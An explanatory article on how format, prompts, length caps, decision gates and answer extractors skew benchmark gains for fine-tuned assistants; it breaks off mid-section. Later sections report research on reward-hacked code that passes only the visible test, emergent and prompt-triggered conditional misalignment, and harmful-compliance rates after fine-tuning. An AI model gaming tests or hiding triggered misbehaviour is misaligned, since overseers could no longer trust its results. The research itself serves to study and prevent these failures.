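# Train-deployment mismatch in fine-tuned assistant models: how differences in format, prompts, cost signals and decision gates can pass for capability gains

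## What an assistant model sees in training and in use

A fine-tuned assistant is a large language model that a developer has trained further, after general training on text, to answer requests. Developers and outside evaluators judge such a model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and they usually credit a higher score to the training. But the score depends not only on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but also on the text that software wraps around each question, the length limit for the reply, any rule about when to answer at all, and the program that extracts the answer from the reply. Train-deployment mismatch is a difference in these conditions between a model's training and its use. Such a difference, or a similar one between two models under comparison, can raise a score without any gain in ability or hide a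 real gain.

Reinforcement learning researchers use a nearly identical phrase, "training-inference mismatch", for a different problem. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to rounding, which makes the software that generates replies and the software that updates the weights assign different probabilities to the same text.

### From text predictor to assistant

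A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that this stays true after chat training. Pretraining on a huge body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, because questions often appear in lists in its training text, as on exam sheets.

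The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects conversations and stores each one as a list of messages with roles: system for standing instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. A chat template turns the list into one string, with special tokens that mark where each message starts and who wrote it, and training continues on these strings as before. The model learns what sort of text follows the marker that opens an assistant's turn. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers would make either model drastically worse.

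Reinforcement learning comes after that, or in some recipes replaces it. The model samples its own replies, a reward function grades each one, and the update makes the better-graded replies more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades each reply by checking its answer, mostly in mathematics and code. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used about the simplest reward possible: 1 if the reply contains the correct final answer, 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to maximize the average reward.

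The model samples its replies inside a template, so its reward can rise because it reasons better or because it has got used to the template. A program has to find the final answer before it can grade it, so a correct answer in an unexpected place may receive no reward.

The line between base model and assistant is also less sharp than the names suggest. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B needed extra training of its output layer before it would follow the chat template, while Qwen3-8B already followed it as a base model. The "before" model in a comparison can therefore have had some training in one interface and none in another.

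### One question, from text to score

Here are three ways to ask a model "What is 23 × 17?", whose answer is 391. Special tokens are described in words.

| Form | What the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Bare text | What is 23 × 17? |
| Chat template | a marker that opens the user's turn; What is 23 × 17?; a marker that closes the turn; a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Chat template that asks for a boxed answer | a marker that opens the system message; "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within `\boxed{}`."; a closing marker; then everything in the row above |

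(The `\boxed{}` command comes from LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, and draws a frame around what stands inside the braces.)

A person sees the same question in all three prompts, but the model receives three different token sequences, and the probability of every token it writes depends on the whole sequence before it. After the bare text, another exam question is a plausible continuation. After the assistant marker, a reply is far more plausible. After the boxed instruction, the most likely reply is working that ends in a boxed number. Small formatting errors also affect the output. If the software leaves off the last marker, the model may continue writing the user's message, and if it adds the start-of-text token twice, the model performs worse.

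In a product, more text comes before the user's question. The developer's system prompt sets the tone and the rules. If the developer offers tools, such as a calculator, the model has to learn from its input that they exist. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's servers build a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own prompt. Adding a calculator therefore changes the text before every question, including questions that need no arithmetic.

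The input may also contain a cost signal, meaning a price, budget, penalty or effort level that the model can read. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The conversation opens with a total budget of up to a million tokens, and after each tool call a short message gives the running count, for example 35,000 tokens used and 965,000 remaining. Anthropic trains these models to act on the figures, so a test that omits the messages gives the model an input unlike those it was trained on.

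All of this text and the decoding settings together make up the interface, which is everything between the task and the weights. In decoding, software picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model emits an end marker or the reply hits a length cap. The cap can determine the score even if it appears nowhere in the input. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school-maths problems of the GSM8K test set and changed only the cap. Accuracy was 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 (where 59.2% of the replies were still cut off), and 93.18% with 1,024. The rise clearly doesn't reflect learning, because one person ran all the tests on the same weights. If two papers had each tested a different model under a different cap, the cap's effect would be much harder to spot.

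Before there is an answer to grade, a rule called a gate determines whether the model replies from memory, calls a calculator, asks what the user meant, or declines. The gate can sit inside the model or outside it, and Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes both kinds. Claude decides when to call a tool, a sentence in the system prompt can make it more or less likely to do so, and the `tool_choice` setting can force a call. Learned gates also differ between models. When a request lacks a detail that a tool needs, Claude Opus is much more likely to ask for it, while Claude Sonnet may guess.

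Suppose the model answers directly and correctly with "23 × 17 = 391, since 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161." An answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer so that another program can compare it with the key, may still miss it. An extractor that takes the last number in the reply returns 161, and one that accepts only a boxed answer finds nothing. The model scores zero in both cases. These are ordinary rules. Verma applied three plausible extraction rules to a single stored set of replies and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%.

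### What a difference between two scores contains

The path can be written as a function of four things: the weights W, the interface I, the gate G and the extractor E.

S(W, I, G, E) = questions on which the extracted answer is right ÷ questions asked

Dividing by the number of questions answered instead would let a model raise its score by skipping the hard ones. The separation is imperfect because a model that has learned when to decline has part of G in its weights. Writing G separately is still useful because a change in when a model answers can change the score without changing the quality of its answers.

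Let the subscript 0 stand for the baseline, usually the model before fine-tuning, and 1 for the fine-tuned model. The gain that an evaluation reports is

reported gain = S(W₁, I₁, G₁, E₁) − S(W₀, I₀, G₀, E₀).

Four things may differ between the two terms, and the subtraction gives one number. It cannot show which of the four produced it.

The obvious remedy, making I, G and E identical for both models, is nearly right for the extractor, provided that the one extractor can read both models' ways of writing an answer. For the gate, it means that both models may abstain or call tools on the same terms. But an identical interface can be badly unfair. Liu and colleagues found that an untrained 7B maths model scored 0.0% on a benchmark under one popular template and 69.0% with bare questions. If that model is trained under that template and both versions are tested under it, only the weights differ.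 The improvement is then in the weights in the narrow sense, but a good part of it is the ability to cope with the template.

Government evaluators make the same distinction. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria but may need to adapt prompts and settings to each model when they want to learn what it is capable of. Finding suitable prompts and settings takes trial and error, and the official chat template may not be the best choice. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), researchers kept the wording of 200 maths questions fixed and found that applying the chat template lowered accuracy on all six models.

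So the fair comparison gives each model an interface that suits it, found with equal effort, and reads both with the same extractor under the same gate:

fair gain = S(W₁, I₁*, G, E) − S(W₀, I₀*, G, E)

interface gain = reported gain − fair gain

The star marks the suitable interface. In an invented example, a fine-tuned model scores 62 in its training template, which suits it. The baseline scores 40 in that template and 58 in one that suits it. An evaluator who uses the training template for both models reports a gain of 22 points. The fair gain is 4, and the other 18 points are interface gain. If the evaluator instead tests both models in the template that suits the baseline, the fine-tuned model scores 50, and the evaluator reports a loss of 8 points. The fair gain is still 4, so the interface gain is minus 12.

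### Capability, and performance under an interface

The fair gain is meant to track capability, a term that evaluators seldom define. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that they treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what the capability is. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They identify the model with the function its weights compute, from tokens to scores for the next token. They count the tokenizer, the prompt, the sampling procedure and the surrounding software as background conditions. Poor conditions can lower a model's performance without removing its capability, just as an expert at spotting forged vases performs badly in a dark room but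 is still an expert.

In the notation above, performance under a given interface is S with I, G and E fixed, and an evaluator can measure it directly. Capability is a property of W, and an evaluator has to infer it from performance under several reasonable interfaces.

Harding and Sharadin argue that a model can succeed reliably under some interface without having the capability being tested. In their example, a model is told to output 57 whatever it hears, and is then asked for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. A suitable interface makes the task clear without doing it for the model. The more an evaluator tunes a prompt for one model, the more important it is to check that the prompt isn't doing the task itself.

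A serious objection to separating interface gains from gains in ability is that nobody uses bare weights, so a product that always ships with the same template, prompt and tools could be judged as a package. Harding and Sharadin accept a version of this, arguing that the more constant a piece of scaffolding is across all evaluations of a model, the more sense it makes to count it as part of the model. For a buyer choosing between two finished products, the package is the right thing to test. A model that reliably uses the requested format is worth having even if it knows nothing new, because downstream software breaks on badly placed answers and users do not care whether a failure came from ignorance or from formatting. But it is a mistake to call this interface gain new ability and expect it to carry over to another template, another product or a harder task, where a better prompt for the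 old model might have done as much for less money.

### Where the mismatch can sit

In a typical mismatch, a developer tunes a model on short prompts with one template, then deploys it with a long system prompt and a dozen tools. Users generally get less than the training achieved, and a test that copied the training set-up will overstate the performance they get. A product can also outperform its test score if it has better tools or a clearer prompt than the test had. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to approximate real conditions in prompt format, style of interaction and difficulty. It also warns that a misconfigured chat template can degrade a model in ways that barely show in aggregate results, and recommends comparing results with the developer's published scores early on.

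A mismatch between training and test usually lowers the score. It can lower the fine-tuned model's score more, because that model was trained on a particular format, and this can hide a real gain. Verma reports a case of hidden ability, though without a before-and-after comparison. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen3-14B scored 77.20% when it wrote a reply in its chat template and a program extracted the answer letter. It scored 21.10%, about what guessing would give, when the scorer instead compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position after the template, where the model did not reliably put its answer. The same change in scoring lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so adding a constant can't correct for it. Mismatch can also raise scores, for instance when the test allows much longer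 replies than training did.

False gains come most easily from testing the two models under different conditions, such as giving the baseline an unfamiliar template, a tighter cap, or an extractor written for the other model's answer style. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) gives an example in which the measured gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that read only boxed answers, but 9.8 points on the same outputs with one that also read plain-text answers. Different conditions can also favor the baseline. If engineers have refined its prompt for months and the new model runs on default settings, the reported gain will be too small.

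## Choosing the template and prompts used in training

A builder fixes much of the interface before training starts by choosing the template and prompts that will surround every training example. The usual advice is to train with the same template and prompts that the product will use. The evidence supports this advice for skills that depend on format, but on some tasks following it makes no difference or does harm, and since 2024 researchers have found reasons to deliberately depart from it.

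### Keep the existing template or change it

Most builders start from a model that already has a chat template, and keeping it takes no extra work. A new template may add special tokens that the model has to learn from scratch, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods often don't update the layers that would learn them.

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K maths problems in each of five templates, two of which lacked the model's usual turn markers, and tested each resulting model in all five. Accuracy was between 33.0% and 34.0% whenever the training and test templates matched, so the choice of template hardly mattered for maths. Accuracy could fall sharply when the templates differed. The model trained in the Alpaca template, a plain-text format, scored 34.0% in that template but 6.1% in the other plain-text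 template, where the untuned model scored 15.3%. An evaluator who tested only in the second template would conclude that the training had badly damaged the model's maths ability.

Safety varied far more. The researchers sent each model 400 direct harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The model trained and tested with only the chat markers gave fully harmful replies to 11.0% of the requests, while the model trained and tested with the Alpaca template did so for 57.5%. Putting the Alpaca wording inside the chat markers lowered the rate only to 46.4%, so the markers don't explain the whole difference. Still, a builder who cared about both maths and safety would have done best using the existing chat template with nothing added.

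A builder who starts from a base model has a freer hand. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a general set of instructions, with and without a chat template, and got these scores in percent:

| Condition | GSM8K (maths) | IFEval (following instructions) | MMLU (knowledge) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 26.2 | 18.0 | 54.1 | 25.6 |
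| Trained and tested with the template | 39.4 | 30.9 | 48.7 | 16.5 |
| Trained with the template, tested without | 23.9 | 16.5 | 48.8 | 30.5 |
| Trained and tested without a template | 43.6 | 31.4 | 51.0 | 12.8 |

Testing the model with the same template used in training raised scores by about 15 points in maths and 14 in following instructions. The model that never saw a template did at least as well on both, so matching the training format seems to matter more than the template's markers. In maths, the same trained weights scored 13 points above the base model when tested with the template and 2 points below when tested without it.

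Matching made no difference on MMLU, and on HumanEval the result reversed. Yun and colleagues suggest that a coding problem already has a clear structure, so a template only adds noise. That doesn't explain why the score was even lower in the last row, where there was no template. Perhaps matching makes the model more likely to reply as an assistant, while HumanEval requires it to continue a half-written function.

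The model scored highest in the experiment when each test prompt received one of five chat formats at random, with 43.9% on GSM8K and 53.4% on IFEval. This result complicates the case for matching. The experiment used one small model, so a builder should repeat the comparison on the tasks the product will face.

Templates also narrow the range of what a model writes. Yun and colleagues asked a model for a random news item 1,024 times. With a bare prompt, the topics ranged over sport, health and politics, but with the chat template they were overwhelmingly science, and making decoding more random did not close the gap. However, the tuned model did better with its template than without it when a reward model picked the best of several replies to each of 805 questions. A lighter format may therefore suit a brainstorming tool but not a help desk.

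### One phrasing or many

If software always sends the same instruction inside the template, as in a pipeline that sorts invoices, training on that one wording is reasonable. When people write the instructions, the wording varies, and the usual remedy is to train on several phrasings of each task.

The most detailed comparison is in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh. Sadrieh trained four base models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written phrasings, and tested them on 11 datasets with other kinds of task. The two small models had all their weights trained. The two 8B models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The thesis compares eight methods:

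| Method | How training uses the phrasings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One phrasing per dataset | Usually the least accurate and least steady |
| All shuffled | All phrasings, in random order | Largest accuracy gain of the plain schedules on three of four models |
| One at a time | One phrasing per batch; the same examples return in the next phrasing | Most accurate plain schedule on Llama-3.2-1B only |
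| All in one batch | Every phrasing of a few examples together | Weakest of the plain schedules with many phrasings |
| PPCL | Adds a penalty when phrasings lead to different output probabilities | Best on Llama-3.1-8B, worse than a single phrasing on both Qwen models |
| CoIN | Adds a term that pulls together the internal representations of one example's phrasings | A plain schedule always equalled or beat it |
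| Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE | Compute a separate update for each phrasing, then merge them | Steadiest on the two small models, no such lead on the 8B models |

The last two methods address conflicts between the gradients for different phrasings of the same examples. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per trainable parameter, that shows which way to change each parameter to reduce the error. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each phrasing. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradients for at least two phrasings had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients, and the average was 19.7% shorter than the typical single gradient.

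The 57% sounds worse than it is. With five phrasings and random signs, about 94% of parameters would show such a conflict. The average cosine between two phrasings' gradients was 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For k gradients of equal length with average cosine c,

length of the average ÷ length of one gradient = √((1 + (k − 1)c) ÷ k).

With k = 5 and c = 0.54, this gives 0.80, which is close to the measured loss, so the phrasings mostly agree. Some of what cancels is probably specific to one phrasing, and a builder who wants a general skill may prefer to lose it.

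Prompt-TIES sets the smallest fifth of each gradient's entries to zero, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude for each parameter, and averages only the entries with that sign. Prompt-DARE instead drops a random fifth of the entries and scales up the rest. On the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variance of an example's score across phrasings. They lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama-3.2-1B but not on Qwen3-0.6B. The advantage disappeared with LoRA.

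Consistent answers can still be wrong. In four of the six difficult examples that Sadrieh inspected by hand, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every phrasing, and in one of those four the answer was wrong. The variance measure also excludes examples that a model solves under no phrasing, so a model can improve its score by going from solving an example under some phrasings to solving it under none. Sadrieh recommends plain shuffling for mean accuracy. Merging makes sense for a fully fine-tuned product that must give users with the same question the same answer.

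Could a builder search for the one best phrasing instead? The thesis gives little hope of that. On average, 54% of the gap between an example's best and worst phrasing came from the pairing of phrasing and example, and no fixed ranking of phrasings could account for it. The best single phrasing for one small model was also the best for the other on only about 30% of datasets. Adding phrasings helped more reliably, with diminishing returns. (The runs with many phrasings also took more training steps. Early tests found no benefit from longer training, but the comparison doesn't hold computation equal.)

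Training on many phrasings can itself create an interface gain. Models trained this way outperformed models trained on a single phrasing by more on held-out examples in the training phrasings than on new tasks in new phrasings, and Sadrieh attributes much of the lead to coverage. Evaluators should therefore keep some phrasings out of training and report the gain on those.

Training prompts need to cover different kinds of question as well as different wordings. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, using ten paraphrased statements for each, then asked about them in question forms absent from training. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When further training replaced an answer, they produced the new one but confirmed both the new and the old. An evaluator could therefore report that the update had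 worked or failed, depending on the question form.

### Train with or without the deployed system prompt

A product's system prompt may hold pages of rules, and training with it in place lets the model practise under the conditions of use. But product teams keep rewriting system prompts, and what the model has learned may depend on the old text. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this effect conditionalization, where a model trained under one fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, may show the new behaviour only when that prompt is present. Some tuned models have the opposite problem and keep their trained answer format when a new prompt specifies another. If the system prompt will change, a sensible compromise is to train on several versions of it and on some examples with none.

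Safety prompts are a special case. Lyu and colleagues studied them on models that are now history, and the result still matters because it goes against the matching rule. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K with and without a system prompt that told it to be helpful, honest and safe. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew a fully harmful reply:

| Model | Tested without the safety prompt | Tested with it |
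|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 27.25 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned without the safety prompt | 22.75 | 4.50 |
| Fine-tuned with the safety prompt | 36.25 | 27.00 |

Harmful compliance in the model tuned without the safety prompt fell from 22.75% to 4.50% when the prompt was added at test. That drop alone proves little, because the untuned model shows an even larger one. The last column gives the more important comparison, since all three models had the same safety prompt at test. Harmful compliance there was 27.00% after training with the prompt and 4.50% after training without it, while maths scores were nearly equal (73.1% and 72.4%). Llama 2 showed the same pattern in harmful compliance (18.08% and 1.08%), but its maths score was 3.5 points lower after training without the prompt.

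Lyu and colleagues call their recipe "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" and say that its mechanism is not well understood. One plausible explanation is that training on thousands of examples in which a cooperative answer follows a safety prompt weakens the link between the prompt and caution, while training without the prompt does not affect that link. A mismatch between training and deployment is not protective in itself, since the worst figure in the table, 36.25%, also comes from a mismatch.

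The same experiment contains a large interface gain. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 solved 6.5% of the maths problems under the safety prompt and 20.6% with the best of the five templates. After fine-tuning with the safety prompt, it solved 33.5% under that prompt. The measured gain is 27.0 points if both models are tested under the safety prompt, but 12.9 points if the baseline is tested with its best template.

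### Training under an instruction that is later removed

In October 2025, two groups published a method called inoculation prompting, which creates a mismatch more deliberately. It is used when training data teach a model something useful together with something unwanted. The builder adds an instruction that requests the unwanted part, trains the model, and then removes the instruction before deployment.

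In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to GSM8K problems in capitalized Spanish and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them under the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the model then answered other questions in English and often in capitals, even though Spanish and capitals always occurred together in its training data.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on coding. Every solution in their training data cheated by passing the one visible test without solving the problem. They trained a Qwen base model on these solutions with an instruction to write code that works only on the provided test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly under normal prompts than it had before training. All four instructions beat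 the 2024 safety-prompt recipe. They think the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples.

Asking for a fault can prevent the model from learning it because training changes the model less when the tokens are already likely. In supervised training, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and this loss pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.95 after the instruction to speak Spanish. The push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more likely, so most of the learning goes into them. Tan and colleagues describe this as making the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general.

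The evidence fits this account fairly well. In four settings, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out the fault more strongly before training worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Instructions about unrelated matters, such as avoiding C#, did much worse, so changing the prompt is not enough by itself. But the method is brittle, and replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if ..." greatly weakened one inoculation.

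Riché and Warncke argue that conditionalization accounts for part of the benefit of inoculation prompting. Across seven set-ups, they found that training with a fixed prompt can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on that prompt. When they varied the prompt's wording during training, the wanted trait came back in normal use, but so did more of the unwanted one. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* gives no exact figure for conditionalization's share of the benefit, which seems to depend strongly on the set-up.

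Inoculation prompting still has practical value. Training a model on a narrow fault such as insecure code can make it misbehave far outside coding, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning.

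### What to test after a deliberate mismatch

A model trained with an inoculation prompt can pass every standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that sentences built like the inoculation prompt can trigger the misbehavior even when they mean the opposite. Training the model on replies it generated itself, or on examples that include reasoning, reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

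The same effect can occur without inoculation. When the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, misaligned answers to standard questions stayed below 0.4%. When a system prompt required answers to the same questions in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3%, although only the format resembled the insecure code.

Replacing the instruction with something more distinctive has not solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied the unwanted behaviour to an invented token, but every related cue the researchers tried raised misalignment without the token. Riché and colleagues replaced the text with a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights. They trained it to show the fault, kept it in place but frozen during the main training, and then discarded it. This left fewer and weaker accidental triggers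 than a prompt did. It also worked on a cipher the model did not yet know, where no prompt could. However, the basic adapter retained less of the wanted behaviour, and the uncertainty across the nine set-ups was wide. Because the adapter contains no instruction, its benefit can't depend on the model reading that the fault is allowed.

An evaluator of such a model should first test it with the deployed prompt, checking for the wanted skill as well as the fault, because conditionalization can suppress both. The evaluator should then try the removed instruction, rewordings of it, its negation, and prompts that share only its keywords or the layout of the training data. Each of these prompts should also be run on the untuned model and on a model trained on the same data without the instruction. Otherwise the evaluator can't distinguish a trigger that training created from ordinary obedience to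 a bad request. The evaluator should also test that obedience separately, because inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked.

### One program for training and serving inputs

These choices matter little if the model receives something other than what the builder intended. Training scripts and product servers are often separate programs, written by different teams, and each may assemble the prompt differently. It is safer for both to call the same function to turn a list of messages into token IDs. Builders should also store the training template with the weights, as Hugging Face's file format allows, so that anyone who loads the model gets the template too.

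Sharing template code between training and deployment slows down a product team that wants to change a prompt quickly, and it copies any mistake to both. If the template is missing a line break, for example, the model will work in-house but fail for an outside evaluator who uses the documented version. Changes to the template therefore need version numbers, like changes to the weights.

Before launch, the builder can run a few dozen conversations through both the training and serving paths and compare the results token by token. The set should include a conversation with no system message (some templates insert a default one), one with a very long system message, one with several turns, and any tool calls or budget messages that the product uses. The comparison needs to use tokens because the visible text can match even when one program reads a marker as a single special token and the other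 reads it as a string of ordinary characters. On the serving side, the builder should record the input just before it reaches the model, after every other program has made its additions. The builder should also check length limits. Yun and colleagues trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and under such a limit a long system prompt can push the answer out of the training example.

If the builder has chosen a deliberate mismatch, the comparison should show exactly one difference, the instruction that was meant to disappear.

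## Giving the untrained model a fair baseline

Builders often test a model before and after training using the training template, which puts the untrained model at a disadvantage if that template doesn't suit it. This matters most for a base model, because it produces likely continuations, which aren't always correct answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing base models for reasoning, describes a base model that continued a multiple-choice question with a wrong option, C, and then explained why C was wrong, as a textbook might. A program that reads only the letter counts this as a reasoning failure.

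### One trained model and four baselines

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba pretrained heavily on maths, with four prompts. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, is a plain-text description of a conversation in which an assistant reasons inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. The Qwen template uses chat markers and a system message with instructions to reason step by step and box the answer. The other two prompts were the question alone and the question with four worked examples. The researchers always selected the most probable next token and limited each response to 3,000 tokens.

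They also trained this model with reinforcement learning in the Qwen template. The result, Oat-Zero-7B, scored 80.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and averaged 51.4% over five maths benchmarks. The table shows those scores minus each of the four baselines.

| Prompt for the untrained model | MATH-500 (%) | Gain (points) | Five-benchmark average (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
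| R1 template | 0.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen template | 50.6 | 29.4 | 26.5 | 24.9 |
| Four worked examples | 61.6 | 18.4 | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Bare question | 69.0 | 11.0 | 38.2 | 13.2 |

An evaluator who followed the usual practice of using the training template for both models would report a gain of 29.4 points, of which 18.4 are interface gain.

The remaining 11.0 points are an estimate too. Liu and colleagues found the best baseline prompt on the benchmarks themselves, which flatters the baseline slightly, and they list Oat-Zero-7B only in its training template, though another might suit it better. The correction also varies by benchmark. On OlympiadBench, a gain of 24.4 points shrinks to 6.3. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition exam, the trained model solved 13 problems, and the untrained model solved 5 in the Qwen template and 6 with bare questions, so nearly all of that gain survives.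 (The paper prints the last score as 0.2%, but its average only works out with 20.0%.)

The fair baseline prompt depends on the base model. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether replies to 500 questions were attempts to answer. The Qwen2.5 models attempted to answer every bare question, while the Llama and DeepSeek models did so more often in the R1 template than when given bare questions. They suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, bare questions are a familiar format for Qwen2.5, and giving them to every model would put Llama at a disadvantage.

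### Training that repairs the damage

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues found that training can recover the performance lost to an unsuitable template. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately in the R1 template, in the Qwen template and on bare questions. Before training, its average over the five benchmarks was 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1% respectively. After training on a suitable set of questions, it was about 40% in all three cases, so the gains were roughly 32, 16 and 7 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable template destroys an ability that training then rebuilds, and that researchers should be more conservative in claiming huge gains from reinforcement learning alone.

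Liu and colleagues also varied the training questions, from 57,000 diverse problems down to 2,000 basic algebra exercises. With the R1 template, the model performed worse when trained on narrow sets of questions. With the Qwen template, training on GSM8K's grade-school problems gave the best result, nearly doubling accuracy on much harder tests. Grade-school arithmetic is unlikely to teach competition maths. It's more plausible, as they argue, that training reinforced correct reasoning the model could already produce. A large gain on a hard test after training on easy questions is a good reason to check the untrained model's baseline.

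Another of the paper's results needs the same check. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B extra pretraining on maths text, and gave one version further training on joined questions and answers. During reinforcement learning, the version with the joined text rose from 0.6% to 50.0% on MATH-500, and the version without it rose from 18.4% to 38.0%. The joined text probably helped, because the final score is 12 points higher. That difference is safer evidence than the 49.4-point rise because it doesn't depend on either baseline. The 0.6% baseline looks rather like Qwen's zero in the R1 template, and the paper gives no bare-question score for comparison.

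### Seven papers with low baselines

In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some of these papers reported large improvements from training on a single example, from random rewards, or from using the model's own confidence as the reward.

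Chandak and colleagues needed no new experiments for their essay. For each of the seven papers, they compared the score reported for the model before training with the same model's score in Alibaba's official releases or in a separate project that had re-evaluated many models under standard conditions. Both sources used simple prompts. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was so much lower that they could not tell what training had added. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested. They suspected ordinary faults, such as the wrong answer format, poor answer extraction, an unsuitable sampling temperature, a tighter length cap, or no worked examples.

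Their first case is *Spurious Rewards*, which reported 49.4% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The standardized evaluation gave 64.3%. With the higher baseline, the gain from training with correct rewards falls from 28.8 points to 13.9, and the gain from rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, falls from 16.4 to 1.5. Graphcore Research's short review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, makes the same correction and finds that almost nothing remains of the second gain.

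The choice of baseline also seems to matter for the single-example paper. It reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 after training on one problem, a gain of 37.6 points. Liu and colleagues tested the same untrained model and found that it scored 33.0% in the Qwen template and 61.8% on bare questions. The gain over the bare-question score is 11.8 points.

A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, pointed out that these corrections subtract a baseline measured by one group from a trained score measured by another. The better evaluation might add 15 points to both models, in which case the original gain would stand. The authors agreed that someone should ideally re-test everything under one set-up, but said that as far as they knew the papers' trained weights had not been released. Their main point was that if a change of inference settings can raise accuracy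 as much as training does, it is unclear that training improves reasoning. The commenter suggested that the papers had offered too little evidence for their conclusions, though the conclusions could still be true, and the authors agreed.

The objection is methodologically sound, but an equal gain is unlikely in the *Spurious Rewards* case. The model trained on correct rewards scored about 78%, so another 15 points would put it at 93%. Liu and colleagues measured 83.6% for Alibaba's own fully trained assistant version of the same model.

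Some of the official baselines also included worked examples, while some of the trained models were tested without any. Chandak and colleagues admit that this isn't fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether training was worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much the weights improved, since worked examples might have helped the trained models too.

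### Two tokens in place of training

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tried a much smaller change to the interface. They started every reply with the same two tokens and let the base model write the rest. Because the tokens were the same for every problem, they could not contain any part of an answer.

To find a good opening, the researchers first listed the 20 that the model itself was most likely to produce, averaged over 100 problems from the MATH training set. They then sampled 16 replies with each opening to each of 30 training problems, and measured how much the final answers agreed. The measure is the entropy of the answers to a problem,

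H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of replies that give answer a. If all 16 replies agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers it is 1, and if all 16 differ it is 4. The opening with the lowest average wins, provided that it doesn't produce many more replies with no answer at all. The search never uses the correct answers.

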